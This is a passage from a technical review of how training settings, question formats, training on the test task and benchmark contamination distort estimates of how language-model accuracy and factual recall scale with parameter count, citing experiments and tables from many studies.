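| 5 million | 0.013 | 41,000 |
| 108 million | 0.0047 | 328,000 |
| 901 million | 0.0024 | 1.3 million |

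Raising the learning rate of a 901-million-parameter model to four times the recommended value increased its loss by 0.048. That is about a quarter of the 0.19 difference that the Chinchilla formula predicts between models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens. Poor settings can increase the loss of small models far more. At the lowest compute budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the other settings each cut the loss by up to 0.5, while at the highest budgets neither made much difference. The slope of loss against scale is therefore too steep if the settings suit only the large models, and too flat if they suit only the small ones.

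### The Kaplan–Hoffmann disagreement

The best-known case is a disagreement over how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Both sides expressed the best model size as a power of training compute:

N_best ∝ C^a

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated a, the exponent relating optimal model size to compute, at 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With a million times the compute, the optimal model is about 24,000 times larger if the exponent is 0.73 and 1,000 times larger if it is 0.50. Both groups estimated the exponent by comparing models of different sizes, so anything that handicaps one size can distort it, as it can distort a slope of accuracy on size.

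Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, with a decay planned for about 130 billion tokens, which put shorter runs at a disadvantage. Later work found that the schedule explained little of the difference.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put most of it down to counting. Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings out of both parameters and compute, and many of their models were tiny. Pearce and Song related the two parameter counts by

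N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the non-embedding count. A model that grows from 1 million to 10 million non-embedding parameters grows only from 5.7 million to 20.2 million in total. The same growth therefore looks much faster on the non-embedding count, which raises the exponent.

They put this relation into the Chinchilla formula and simulated models ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the re-estimated ones. They then trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million total parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. However, the simulation applies the formula to models far smaller than any used to fit it, and the real models were also very small.

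*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* helps explain why the counting problem affects Hoffmann's study less than the other. Reasonable alternative parameter counts barely changed the results from Hoffmann's data, although adding a constant to every count could change them. Most of the Hoffmann group's models had more than 500 million parameters, so embeddings made up a smaller share of the total.

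### Warm-up, decay and batch size

Porian and colleagues ran a larger test, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and more than 900 training runs. They started by closely imitating Kaplan's setup, then corrected one thing at a time. Their starting exponent was well above Kaplan's 0.73 because the Kaplan group had measured 0.88 and then lowered it to allow for an unsuitable batch size.

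| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Plus compute of the output layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Plus shorter warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Plus decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The first correction is to include the output embedding table when counting compute. Leaving it out understates compute by roughly 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Including it lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17, less than Pearce and Song attributed to counting. The larger experiment deserves more weight, though its models also covered only part of the range that Kaplan's group studied.

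Warm-up accounted for another 0.10. Kaplan and colleagues warmed up every model for 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model needs only about 100 million tokens, so its run would end long before the learning rate reached its peak. The small models had to train on extra tokens to get through the warm-up. This made very small models trained for a long time look best at low compute budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow too quickly with compute.

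Porian and colleagues instead warmed up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters. They tested other warm-up lengths on a model with 108 million parameters and about 2.1 billion training tokens. Warm-ups from a quarter of the recommended length to eight times that length changed the loss by less than 0.02. At 16 times, when warm-up took up most of the run, the loss rose by 0.054.

Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and the optimizer's β₂ setting for each model size lowered the exponent by another 0.08 to 0.11, compared with the setup that had the shorter warm-up and no decay. With Kaplan's batch of 524,000 tokens, a 5-million-parameter model would take only about 200 steps to process its 100 million tokens. The tuned batch allows about 2,500 steps. Small batches give noisier estimates of which way to move the weights, so the optimizer has to average over more steps when it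 scales its updates. β₂ controls how long that average is.

The effect of tuning depends little on the order of the corrections. When Porian and colleagues tuned the settings but kept the original warm-up and compute count, the exponent fell from 0.84 to 0.72, close to Kaplan's adjusted figure of 0.73. The exponent also fell in Pearce and Song's tiny models, from 0.58 with one learning rate for all sizes to 0.49 with the best rate for each size.

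Learning-rate decay moved the exponent by only about 0.03, and the tuned models reached Hoffmann's result without it. That refutes Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. But decay did lower the loss, especially at larger compute budgets. A study that trains without decay can therefore get the right exponent and still understate how good the larger models could be.

The close match to Hoffmann's exponent calls for some caution because Porian and colleagues tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio is usually associated with Hoffmann's result, so tuning there could have favoured it. But they estimated that tuning separately for every ratio would change the exponent by less than 0.032. They expect all three problems to shrink in larger models, so the smallest models in a comparison are the main concern.

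### Transferring settings across sizes

Trying dozens of learning rates on a very large model takes too much compute, so researchers usually tune a small model and use a formula to convert its settings for the large one. The best-known method is maximal update parametrization (μP).

Each number in a layer is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the previous layer. With a common optimizer such as Adam, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, and the effects of these moves tend to add up. Doubling a layer's width therefore about doubles how much its output changes per step. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) explains that μP divides the learning rate of each weight matrix by the width but leaves the rate unchanged for smaller sets of weights, such as biases. μP also adjusts the random starting values. A rate of 0.01 that works at width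 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096.

*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that researchers have validated the method in models with up to 6.7 billion parameters and studied it in models with up to 10 billion. The theory is less developed. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only linear networks, which lack the nonlinear steps that language models rely on.

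There is also some doubt about why μP works. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that μP's assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, keeps updates comparable across widths. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also notes that longer runs need adjusted weight decay. Applying μP to a model family while leaving weight decay at a default value may therefore leave some sizes better tuned than others.

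Depth is harder because adding layers changes how their contributions accumulate (*Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, 2026). Newer methods that cover both width and depth look promising. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends one of them, CompleteP, to batch size and training length. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) used CompleteP on models that generate text by refining noise rather than writing one token at a time, and found that the best learning rate was largely independent of size.

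A rule fitted to small models can still give wrong predictions for larger ones. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, the blogger lucaslingle forecast the best learning rate for a model with 4.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and the forecast was off by a factor of about four.

### Width and depth

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in shape, with one having many narrow layers and the other a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that shape hardly matters within reasonable limits. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. But they also found that loss falls as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so making up a 3% difference would take about 50% more parameters. An effect of that size is small across six orders of magnitude but large when comparing models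 with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

A simple formula shows why moderate differences in shape do little harm. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) considers a loss with separate penalties for limited width w and limited depth d. In the simplest version, at a fixed number of tokens,

L = E + A_w / w + A_d / d

The number of weights in the layers is proportional to d × w². Under this formula, the best ratio of width to depth stays constant as models grow. At a fixed parameter count, doubling the depth raises the two penalties by only 11% in total, but quadrupling it raises them by 42%. A developer who enlarged models only by adding width would move further from the best shape with each increase, which would flatten the slope.

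*Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) studies shape directly with a suite of 22 models. They have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 layers, and each was trained on 350 billion tokens. To avoid confusing shape with tuning, *Gemstones* sets the learning rate to 5 / (width × √depth), so models with the same number of weights in their layers get the same rate, whatever their shape.

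Deeper models did better for the same training compute. Among models with about 1 billion parameters, average benchmark accuracy rose as the number of layers increased from 8 to 18 to 36. Wider models did better for the same hours of processor time, probably because the team's method of splitting the work suited them. Some of the widest models had spikes in loss, which the researchers handled by going back to earlier checkpoints and changing the learning rates of the most extreme models. Some of the apparent advantage of depth could therefore come from tuning.

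It is also unclear whether depth helps factual recall. The benchmarks included MMLU and several tests of common sense, but none required models to produce facts without answer options. Allen-Zhu and Li found that shape made little difference to how many synthetic facts a model could store.

The suite also shows how much an exponent can depend on easily overlooked choices. With one fitting method, McLeish and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.46 from all the main checkpoints, 0.51 after halving the learning rates, and 0.80 from only the checkpoints beyond 120 billion tokens. That range is wider than the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's exponents. Using checkpoints with a decayed learning rate gave 0.60, which suggests that decay may matter more than Porian and colleagues found. But a second fitting method gave 0.70 with and without decay, so the discrepancy may come from the fitting.

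### Tuning and factual recall

All the exponents above are based on loss, and evidence about factual recall is thin. The clearest comes from *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), which trained Gemma-3-1B further on newer text at nine learning rates. Scores on questions about news events peaked at a rate of about 0.00003 and fell sharply at higher rates, though some of those higher rates improved accuracy on general benchmarks. A developer who tunes each size for general performance could therefore choose a learning rate that is poor for factual recall.

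Batch size matters too, but the evidence is mixed on whether smaller batches help. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tuned each of its models separately and found that learning new facts in post-training required smaller batches than usual. Chang and colleagues found that, in pretraining, smaller batches made a model forget new facts faster. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) added facts to the training of Pythia-160M with batches of 32 and 1,024 sequences. The model memorized stated facts better than it inferred new ones at both batch sizes, but the study warns against comparing absolute scores between the two sizes. Fitting a slope across models trained with different batch sizes requires such a comparison.

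The role of learning-rate decay is even less clear. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. The model learned the largest share of facts in the final interval, when its learning rate was lowest. This doesn't show that the low rate helped, because the model had also processed more text by then.

These experiments show that settings can change how much a model recalls, but they don't show how much the settings change the slope of recall on parameter count. To measure that, researchers would need to tune several sizes in a model suite separately and score each version on factual questions.

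### One recipe or the best recipe for each size

A researcher can give every size the same settings or look for the best settings for each. The two designs are related by a simple formula. Call the extra loss that a model suffers under shared settings, compared with its own best settings, its penalty. Then

gap with shared settings = gap with best settings + small model's penalty − large model's penalty

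Suppose the gap between the small and large models is 0.19 when each uses its best settings. A penalty of 0.05 for the small model alone raises the measured gap to 0.24, and the same penalty for the large model alone lowers it to 0.14. Using a shared design for both models gives the right gap only if their penalties are equal.

Training every size with the same recipe estimates the effect of adding parameters and changing nothing else. This is useful for studying how training unfolds, because differences in settings can't explain the results. Training each size with its best recipe estimates what extra parameters add when every model is trained well, which is closer to what most claims about size and knowledge mean. McLeish and colleagues compromised by using one formula to set a learning rate for each size. This approach works only as well as the formula does.

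Searching for the best recipe also introduces bias if researchers tune small models thoroughly but guess the settings for large ones. The large models then perform worse than they could, which makes the slope of the scaling curve too flat. A proper search among small models can be practical, though. Porian and colleagues used slightly less compute for tuning than for the two scaling experiments that relied on the results. They later calculated that they could have found similar settings with about 7% of that compute by tuning only models with up to 57 million parameters.

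Researchers can run a check with less compute by retraining the smallest model, and the largest one their compute budget allows, at half and double the learning rate, then testing all the versions on the same factual questions. If the scores barely change, a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the slope. If one model improves much more than the other, the researchers should tune every size again before attributing the difference to parameter count.

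## Question format and training on the test task

Two models can have learned the same fact and still score differently, because a test also measures how well a model handles the question format. If larger models handle the format better, the slope of accuracy against size reflects this skill as well as knowledge.

### Picking a letter or scoring the answer

Researchers score multiple-choice tests in two main ways. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) illustrates both with a school science question: "Earth's core is primarily composed of which of the following materials?" The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

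In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D and ends with "Answer:". The researcher compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters as the next token, and the model is right if the correct letter has the highest probability. In cloze evaluation, the prompt contains the question and "Answer:" but doesn't list the options. The researcher adds each option in turn and scores it, and the model is right if the correct option gets the best score.

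Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so most cloze scores include a correction. One common method divides the log-probability by the number of characters in the answer. Another subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:")

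Cloze evaluation resembles pretraining, where the model predicts ordinary text. In the letter format, the model also has to match the correct answer to its letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls this ability symbol binding and reports that models vary greatly in it. An example question in *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) states that corn is yellow and then asks what color corn is. Since the prompt supplies the fact, a model that fails such a question probably can't reliably match answers to letters.

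A small calculation shows how matching can distort a slope. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers, can match a known answer to its letter in a share m of cases, and otherwise guesses among four options. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = 25% + 75% × k × m

If a tenfold increase in parameters raises k from 0.2 to 0.4 while m stays at 1, accuracy rises by 15 points. If m also rises from 0 to 1, accuracy rises by 30 points, although the gain in knowledge is the same.

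Real models show the same problem. Gu and colleagues published both kinds of score for 15 base models in their OLMES study. The table gives MMLU results for four pairs of models, with slopes in points per tenfold increase in parameters.

| Models | Letter scores | Cloze scores | Letter slope | Cloze slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, 6.9B | 26.5%, 25.4% | 31.1%, 37.7% | −1 | 8 |
| OLMo 1B, 7B | 26.6%, 28.3% | 33.4%, 40.5% | 2 | 8 |
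| Llama 2 7B, 13B | 46.2%, 55.8% | 44.4%, 47.6% | 36 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B | 66.6%, 79.8% | 51.1%, 60.7% | 14 | 10 |

The cloze slopes are all between 8 and 12, while the letter slopes range from −1 to 36. With letters, both Pythia models score close to chance, so extra parameters seem to add nothing, even though the cloze scores show that the larger model has learned more. The two Llama 2 models seem to fall in the size range where matching answers to letters is still improving, and less than a doubling in size adds almost 10 points to the letter score.

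Matching can also improve without a change in size. The April 2024 version of OLMo 7B scored 54.4% with letters, 26 points above the original, but its cloze score was only 2 points above the original's. Its letter scores stayed near chance for about 400 billion tokens of training before rising.

Cloze evaluation can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", and it understates how well strong models can answer questions. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when it answered by letter, but only 69.0% in cloze evaluation. Cloze slopes may therefore be too flat among the best models.

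The better format also depends on the test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models without worked examples. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% in cloze evaluation. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% in cloze evaluation.

### Prompts, examples and scoring code

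Even researchers who agree on a format can get different scores for the same model. In 2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, gave LLaMA-65B an MMLU score far below its published result. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the test: the original code from the Berkeley team behind MMLU, Stanford's HELM, and the EleutherAI Harness that the leaderboard used.

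Their prompts differed slightly. HELM and the Harness put "Question:" before each question, and the Harness added "Choices:" and left out the line that names the subject. The scoring rules differed more:

- The original code compares the probabilities of the four letters, even if some other word is more probable than all of them.
- HELM takes the most probable output and marks it wrong unless it is the correct letter.
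- The Harness, in its January 2023 version, compares the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of a letter and the text after it.

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |

From the smallest LLaMA to the largest, accuracy rises by 29 points per tenfold increase in parameters with the original code and by 15 with the Harness. Falcon-40B scores higher than LLaMA-65B with the Harness but almost 8 points lower with the original code. The scoring rule probably explains most of these differences, since the original code and HELM give nearly the same LLaMA scores despite small differences in their prompts. But Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scoring rule separately. Contributors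 later changed the Harness to match the original code.

All three programs put five worked examples before each question, which makes a model more likely to answer with a letter. Lee and colleagues tried up to ten examples and found that they helped most in the format less suited to the test. Even then, models often scored lower than they did in the better format with no examples. Too few examples may therefore lower the scores of models that handle the letter format badly, which are often the small ones in a comparison across sizes.

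Mistakes in scoring code matter too. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found that the Harness scored the official solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, at only about 70%. They helped correct the Harness and warn that some mathematics scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

One remedy is to rerun every model under the same conditions. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes such an exercise, with the same prompts for all the major models except Claude and the same five examples per subject for every model. OLMES goes further and fixes each choice in advance for ten multiple-choice tests:

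- the exact wording of the prompt, down to the space before each letter
- five hand-picked examples per test, with the correct letters spread evenly
- the length correction for cloze scores, chosen separately for each test
- the sample of questions and the method of averaging, which for MMLU gives each of the 57 subjects equal weight

When Gu and colleagues changed the wording of the OLMES prompt, its examples, or both on three tests, the average over the versions stayed within 1.4 points of the standard score. Small changes to a sensible prompt therefore matter much less than the format or the scoring rule.

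OLMES also runs each test in both formats and keeps the higher score. This is a fair way to rank models, but it can steepen the slope of score against size, because it keeps the cloze scores of small models and the letter scores of large ones. From Pythia 1B to Llama 3 70B, the MMLU score rises by 48.7 points under this rule, but by 29.6 points if the cloze score is used for both models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applies the same rule to some tests but uses only the letter format for MMLU, because all the models it compares do much better that way. A study of the effect of model size should report both formats for every model and fit a separate slope to each format.

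### Training on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a benchmark's format by pretraining it on material that resembles the benchmark in form but doesn't contain its questions. This is called training on the test task. Qwen 1.5 and the April 2024 OLMo were pretrained partly on instruction data, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of its pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the pretraining mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking benchmark scores. These practices are legitimate, but they raise scores by different amounts in different models.

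Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, when technical reports began to mention such practices, and fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − log C₀) + θ × new

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is training compute, and C₀ is the compute at which accuracy begins to rise above chance. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

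They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. Both gaps shrank to about half a point. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, which would be expected if the newer models had already been trained on similar data.

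To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to reproduce the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups cut each gap to 0.6 points. A classifier given only compute and MMLU accuracy could tell newer models from older ones 65% of the time, but newer models from fine-tuned older ones only 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

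They also changed the format of the tests. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze evaluation, and MMLU uses answer letters. The table gives the absolute gap, in points, between newer and older models in each format.

| Test | Cloze | Letters | Letters after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The gaps between newer and older models are statistically significant only when the models answer by letter and have not yet been fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning data worked for all three tests, so the newer models' advantage was mainly skill at multiple-choice questions. On this evidence, much of their lead on MMLU did not come from extra knowledge.

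This matters for claims about size whenever model age and model size are correlated. Suppose the share of newer models in a sample rises by 50 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving age out of the regression adds about 7.3 × 0.5, or 3.7 points, to the MMLU slope.

The effect also shows up in comparisons between model families. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 did better than Llama 2 and Pythia at equal compute, and no Pythia model beat chance on MMLU, so it was unclear whether making Pythia larger helped. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same curve.

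Fine-tuning also lowers the training compute needed to beat chance. Among the older models, this threshold, C₀, fell on MMLU from 1.3 × 10²² operations to about 6 × 10²⁰ after fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions. In a suite trained on 300 billion tokens, as Pythia was, this would lower the smallest size that beats chance from about 7 billion parameters to 0.3 billion. A straight line also fitted accuracy against log compute better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. An apparently sudden gain in knowledge at 7 billion parameters may therefore be a gain in answering multiple-choice questions, though accuracy thresholds can also produce sudden gains.

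The regression controls for compute, so it doesn't isolate the effect of parameters. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but took similar compute to train.

### Whether fine-tuning hides real differences

The fine-tuned models still ranged widely on MMLU, and the fitted curve explained 99% of the variance. Fine-tuning therefore didn't push every model towards the same score, which would have removed the gaps whatever their cause. The cloze results point to the same conclusion without any fine-tuning, although cloze evaluation can understate differences between strong models.

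On harder tests, some of the gap remained after training on practice questions. On MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, the newer models' lead fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points and was still significant. The practice questions mostly had four options, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reduced MMLU Pro to four options too. On this version, training reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and it was no longer significant. The mismatch in format may explain much of the remaining gap, but some of it could be a real difference in knowledge.

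The half-point gaps are also less precise than they look. A related regression estimated the newer models' remaining advantage at −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The data are therefore consistent with a real lead of more than a point on MMLU and about 6 points on GSM8K.

Fine-tuning may also damage the newer models, since Springer and colleagues found that very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune. Accuracy initially fell for several newer models (Qwen 2, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and two OLMo models), and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had to lower the learning rates for these models. But when they gave every newer model its best learning rate and left the older models' rates unchanged, the MMLU gap only moved from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones.

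Models may also learn facts from the practice questions. At 30 million tokens, the questions are much smaller than any pretraining corpus, but they come from exams and science tests, so they could cover some of the same material as MMLU.

Practice at choosing letters helps little with free recall, where a model has to produce the answer itself. A follow-up paper, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), therefore trained models on each benchmark's own training questions. It tested 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, including Natural Questions, which has no answer options. The researchers tried three learning rates for each model and benchmark and kept the best version.

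Kendall's τ measures how well two benchmarks agree on the ranking of models, and is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average τ across pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 76% of model pairs in the same order before fine-tuning and 88% afterwards.

The change was especially large for Natural Questions, whose average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th of the 61 models on this benchmark before fine-tuning, below a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, and 14th afterward. Differences in preparation can therefore substantially affect free-recall results too.

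For base models, loss on fresh text before fine-tuning was a good predictor of the benchmark rankings afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning creates these consistent rankings. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51.

However, benchmarks can agree without each measuring knowledge well. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variance in scores, up from 70%. Some of the variation that disappeared probably came from uneven training on the test task, but some could have reflected real specialist knowledge, such as that gained from training on more medical text.

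For factual recall, the safest way to train on the test task is to fine-tune on questions of the same form about different facts, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with facts about imaginary people. With real facts, researchers need to check that the practice questions don't give away test answers. Zhang and colleagues note that fine-tuning can be difficult in practice because many newer benchmarks have no training questions and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models.

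### Contamination

Contamination differs from practice with the format, which raises scores on any similar test. It occurs when the training data include the test questions or close paraphrases, so a model can memorize the answers, and it raises scores mainly on the leaked questions.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and planted questions from seven benchmarks at random points in the training text. Different groups of questions appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, and 10,000 questions never appeared. The table compares their smallest and largest models, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

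| Copies of each question | 124 million parameters | 1.6 billion parameters | Slope (points per tenfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 52.1% | 9 |
| 4 | 48.1% | 67.6% | 18 |
| 12 | 56.9% | 82.3% | 23 |
| 36 | 80.7% | 91.9% | 10 |
| 144 | 96.5% | 95.4% | −1 |

Four copies of each test question in the training data double the slope, because the larger model memorizes more from the same number of exposures. With 144 copies, even the smallest model knows nearly every answer, and the slope disappears. Real benchmarks are more likely to be partly contaminated than fully contaminated. If a tenth of the questions had appeared 12 times, the overall slope would rise from about 9 to 10 points.

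The larger models in the table also processed more text, but Bordt and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models of every size on the same 7 billion tokens. In that experiment, putting four copies of a question in the training data raised accuracy by 5 points at 124 million parameters and by 20 points at 1.6 billion.

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result for translation, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Adding ten copies of the German-to-English test late in training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score from 26.5 to 30.0 and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 33.6 to 42.6. Contamination widened the gap between the two sizes from 7 points to almost 13.

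Further training can undo much of the accuracy gain from contamination. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points after training on 40 tokens per parameter but had no detectable effect after 300. Bordt and colleagues also contaminated a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. But in a replication in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), 144 copies still had a significant effect after a long stretch of clean text.

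In a family trained on equal tokens, the smallest models may therefore lose what they learned from leaked questions while the largest retain it, which would steepen the slope further. The evidence is mixed. Schaeffer and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Larger models gained more from the copies at 20 tokens per parameter, but with extra clean text, a 93-million-parameter model lost the benefit more readily than a 34-million-parameter one.

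In the same experiments, models solved nearly all the original problems with about 100 copies, but accuracy fell back to almost zero at every size when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Rewording questions is therefore a useful check on a suspiciously steep slope. A test of factual recall might behave differently, since a memorized answer can stay correct when the wording changes.

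Post-training can change how the advantage from contamination varies with model size. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that, on mathematics tests, the advantage of contaminated models grew with size in base models and after fine-tuning on worked answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the advantage shrank with size and became negative.

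Contamination probably does not explain the newer models' lead in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. If the newer models had memorized the ARC and HellaSwag questions, they should also have led in the usual cloze evaluation, but they did not.

### One fact in several formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, give reason to doubt what this section has assumed so far, that a model either knows a fact or doesn't and the question format determines whether the knowledge shows. They followed 230 facts, such as capitals and company headquarters, through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from pretraining to post-training. At each checkpoint they tested every fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and judging whether a statement is true.

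If all the formats drew on one store of facts, a fact should become available in a new format as soon as two conditions hold:

1. The model can already retrieve that fact in some other format.
2. The model can handle the new format, which the researchers took to mean retrieving at least 25% of the facts in it.

In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the fact became available later than the expected checkpoint or never. The share was 50.3% for OLMo 3.1 32B, a model more than four times the size. Under a stricter standard for retrieving a fact, the share was 49.2% for the smaller model and 33.5% for the larger one, so it is unclear whether size helps.

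Facts also transferred more often from formats that require producing an answer than from formats that require recognizing one. Facts that a model could produce in open questions or blanks became available on time in 40% to 90% of cases for most other formats. For facts that it could only recognize, in multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, the range was 3% to 42%. Choosing the right option from a list requires less knowledge of a fact than producing it.

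Elhelo and colleagues also searched several models for weights that mattered to one fact in one format. In OLMo 2 7B, removing such weights cut accuracy on official languages by 29% to 89% in the targeted format and by no more than 8% in the others. Because the search was designed to find such weights, the result shows that a model can store a fact partly separately for different formats, not that the formats share nothing. Most of the facts were well known, and rarer ones could behave differently.

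Better prompting therefore cannot remove all the effects of question format. Even when every model has had the same training in answering with option letters, multiple-choice scores show how recognition improves with size, and recall may improve at a different rate. Testing whether larger models recall more facts requires questions that don't list the possible answers.

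## Free answers, refusals and scoring rules

When a test asks "Who composed the Enigma Variations?" and lists no options, a model can decline to answer, guess, or reply so vaguely that the grader has to decide what the reply amounts to. A rough formula shows how these behaviours enter the score:

accuracy = k × (1 − r) + (1 − k) × g × q

Here k is the share of answers the model knows, r is the share of those it declines to give, g is the share of the remaining questions on which it guesses, and q is the share of guesses that are right. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters raises k from 40% to 56%. With no refusals and no guesses, accuracy rises by 16 points. If the larger model declines a quarter of the questions it could have answered and the smaller model declines none, the rise shrinks to 2 points. If instead both models guess whenever they don't know the answer, and one guess in ten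 is right, the rise is about 14 points.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is the source of the figure of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and is the largest test of this kind across model sizes. It began with 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones, and 557 came from the public database Wikidata. For another 345, a model must give a computer scientist's research field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. Most of the rest were handwritten. The easiest tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, and the hardest includes one about which country contains Tadekho Hill (Canada).

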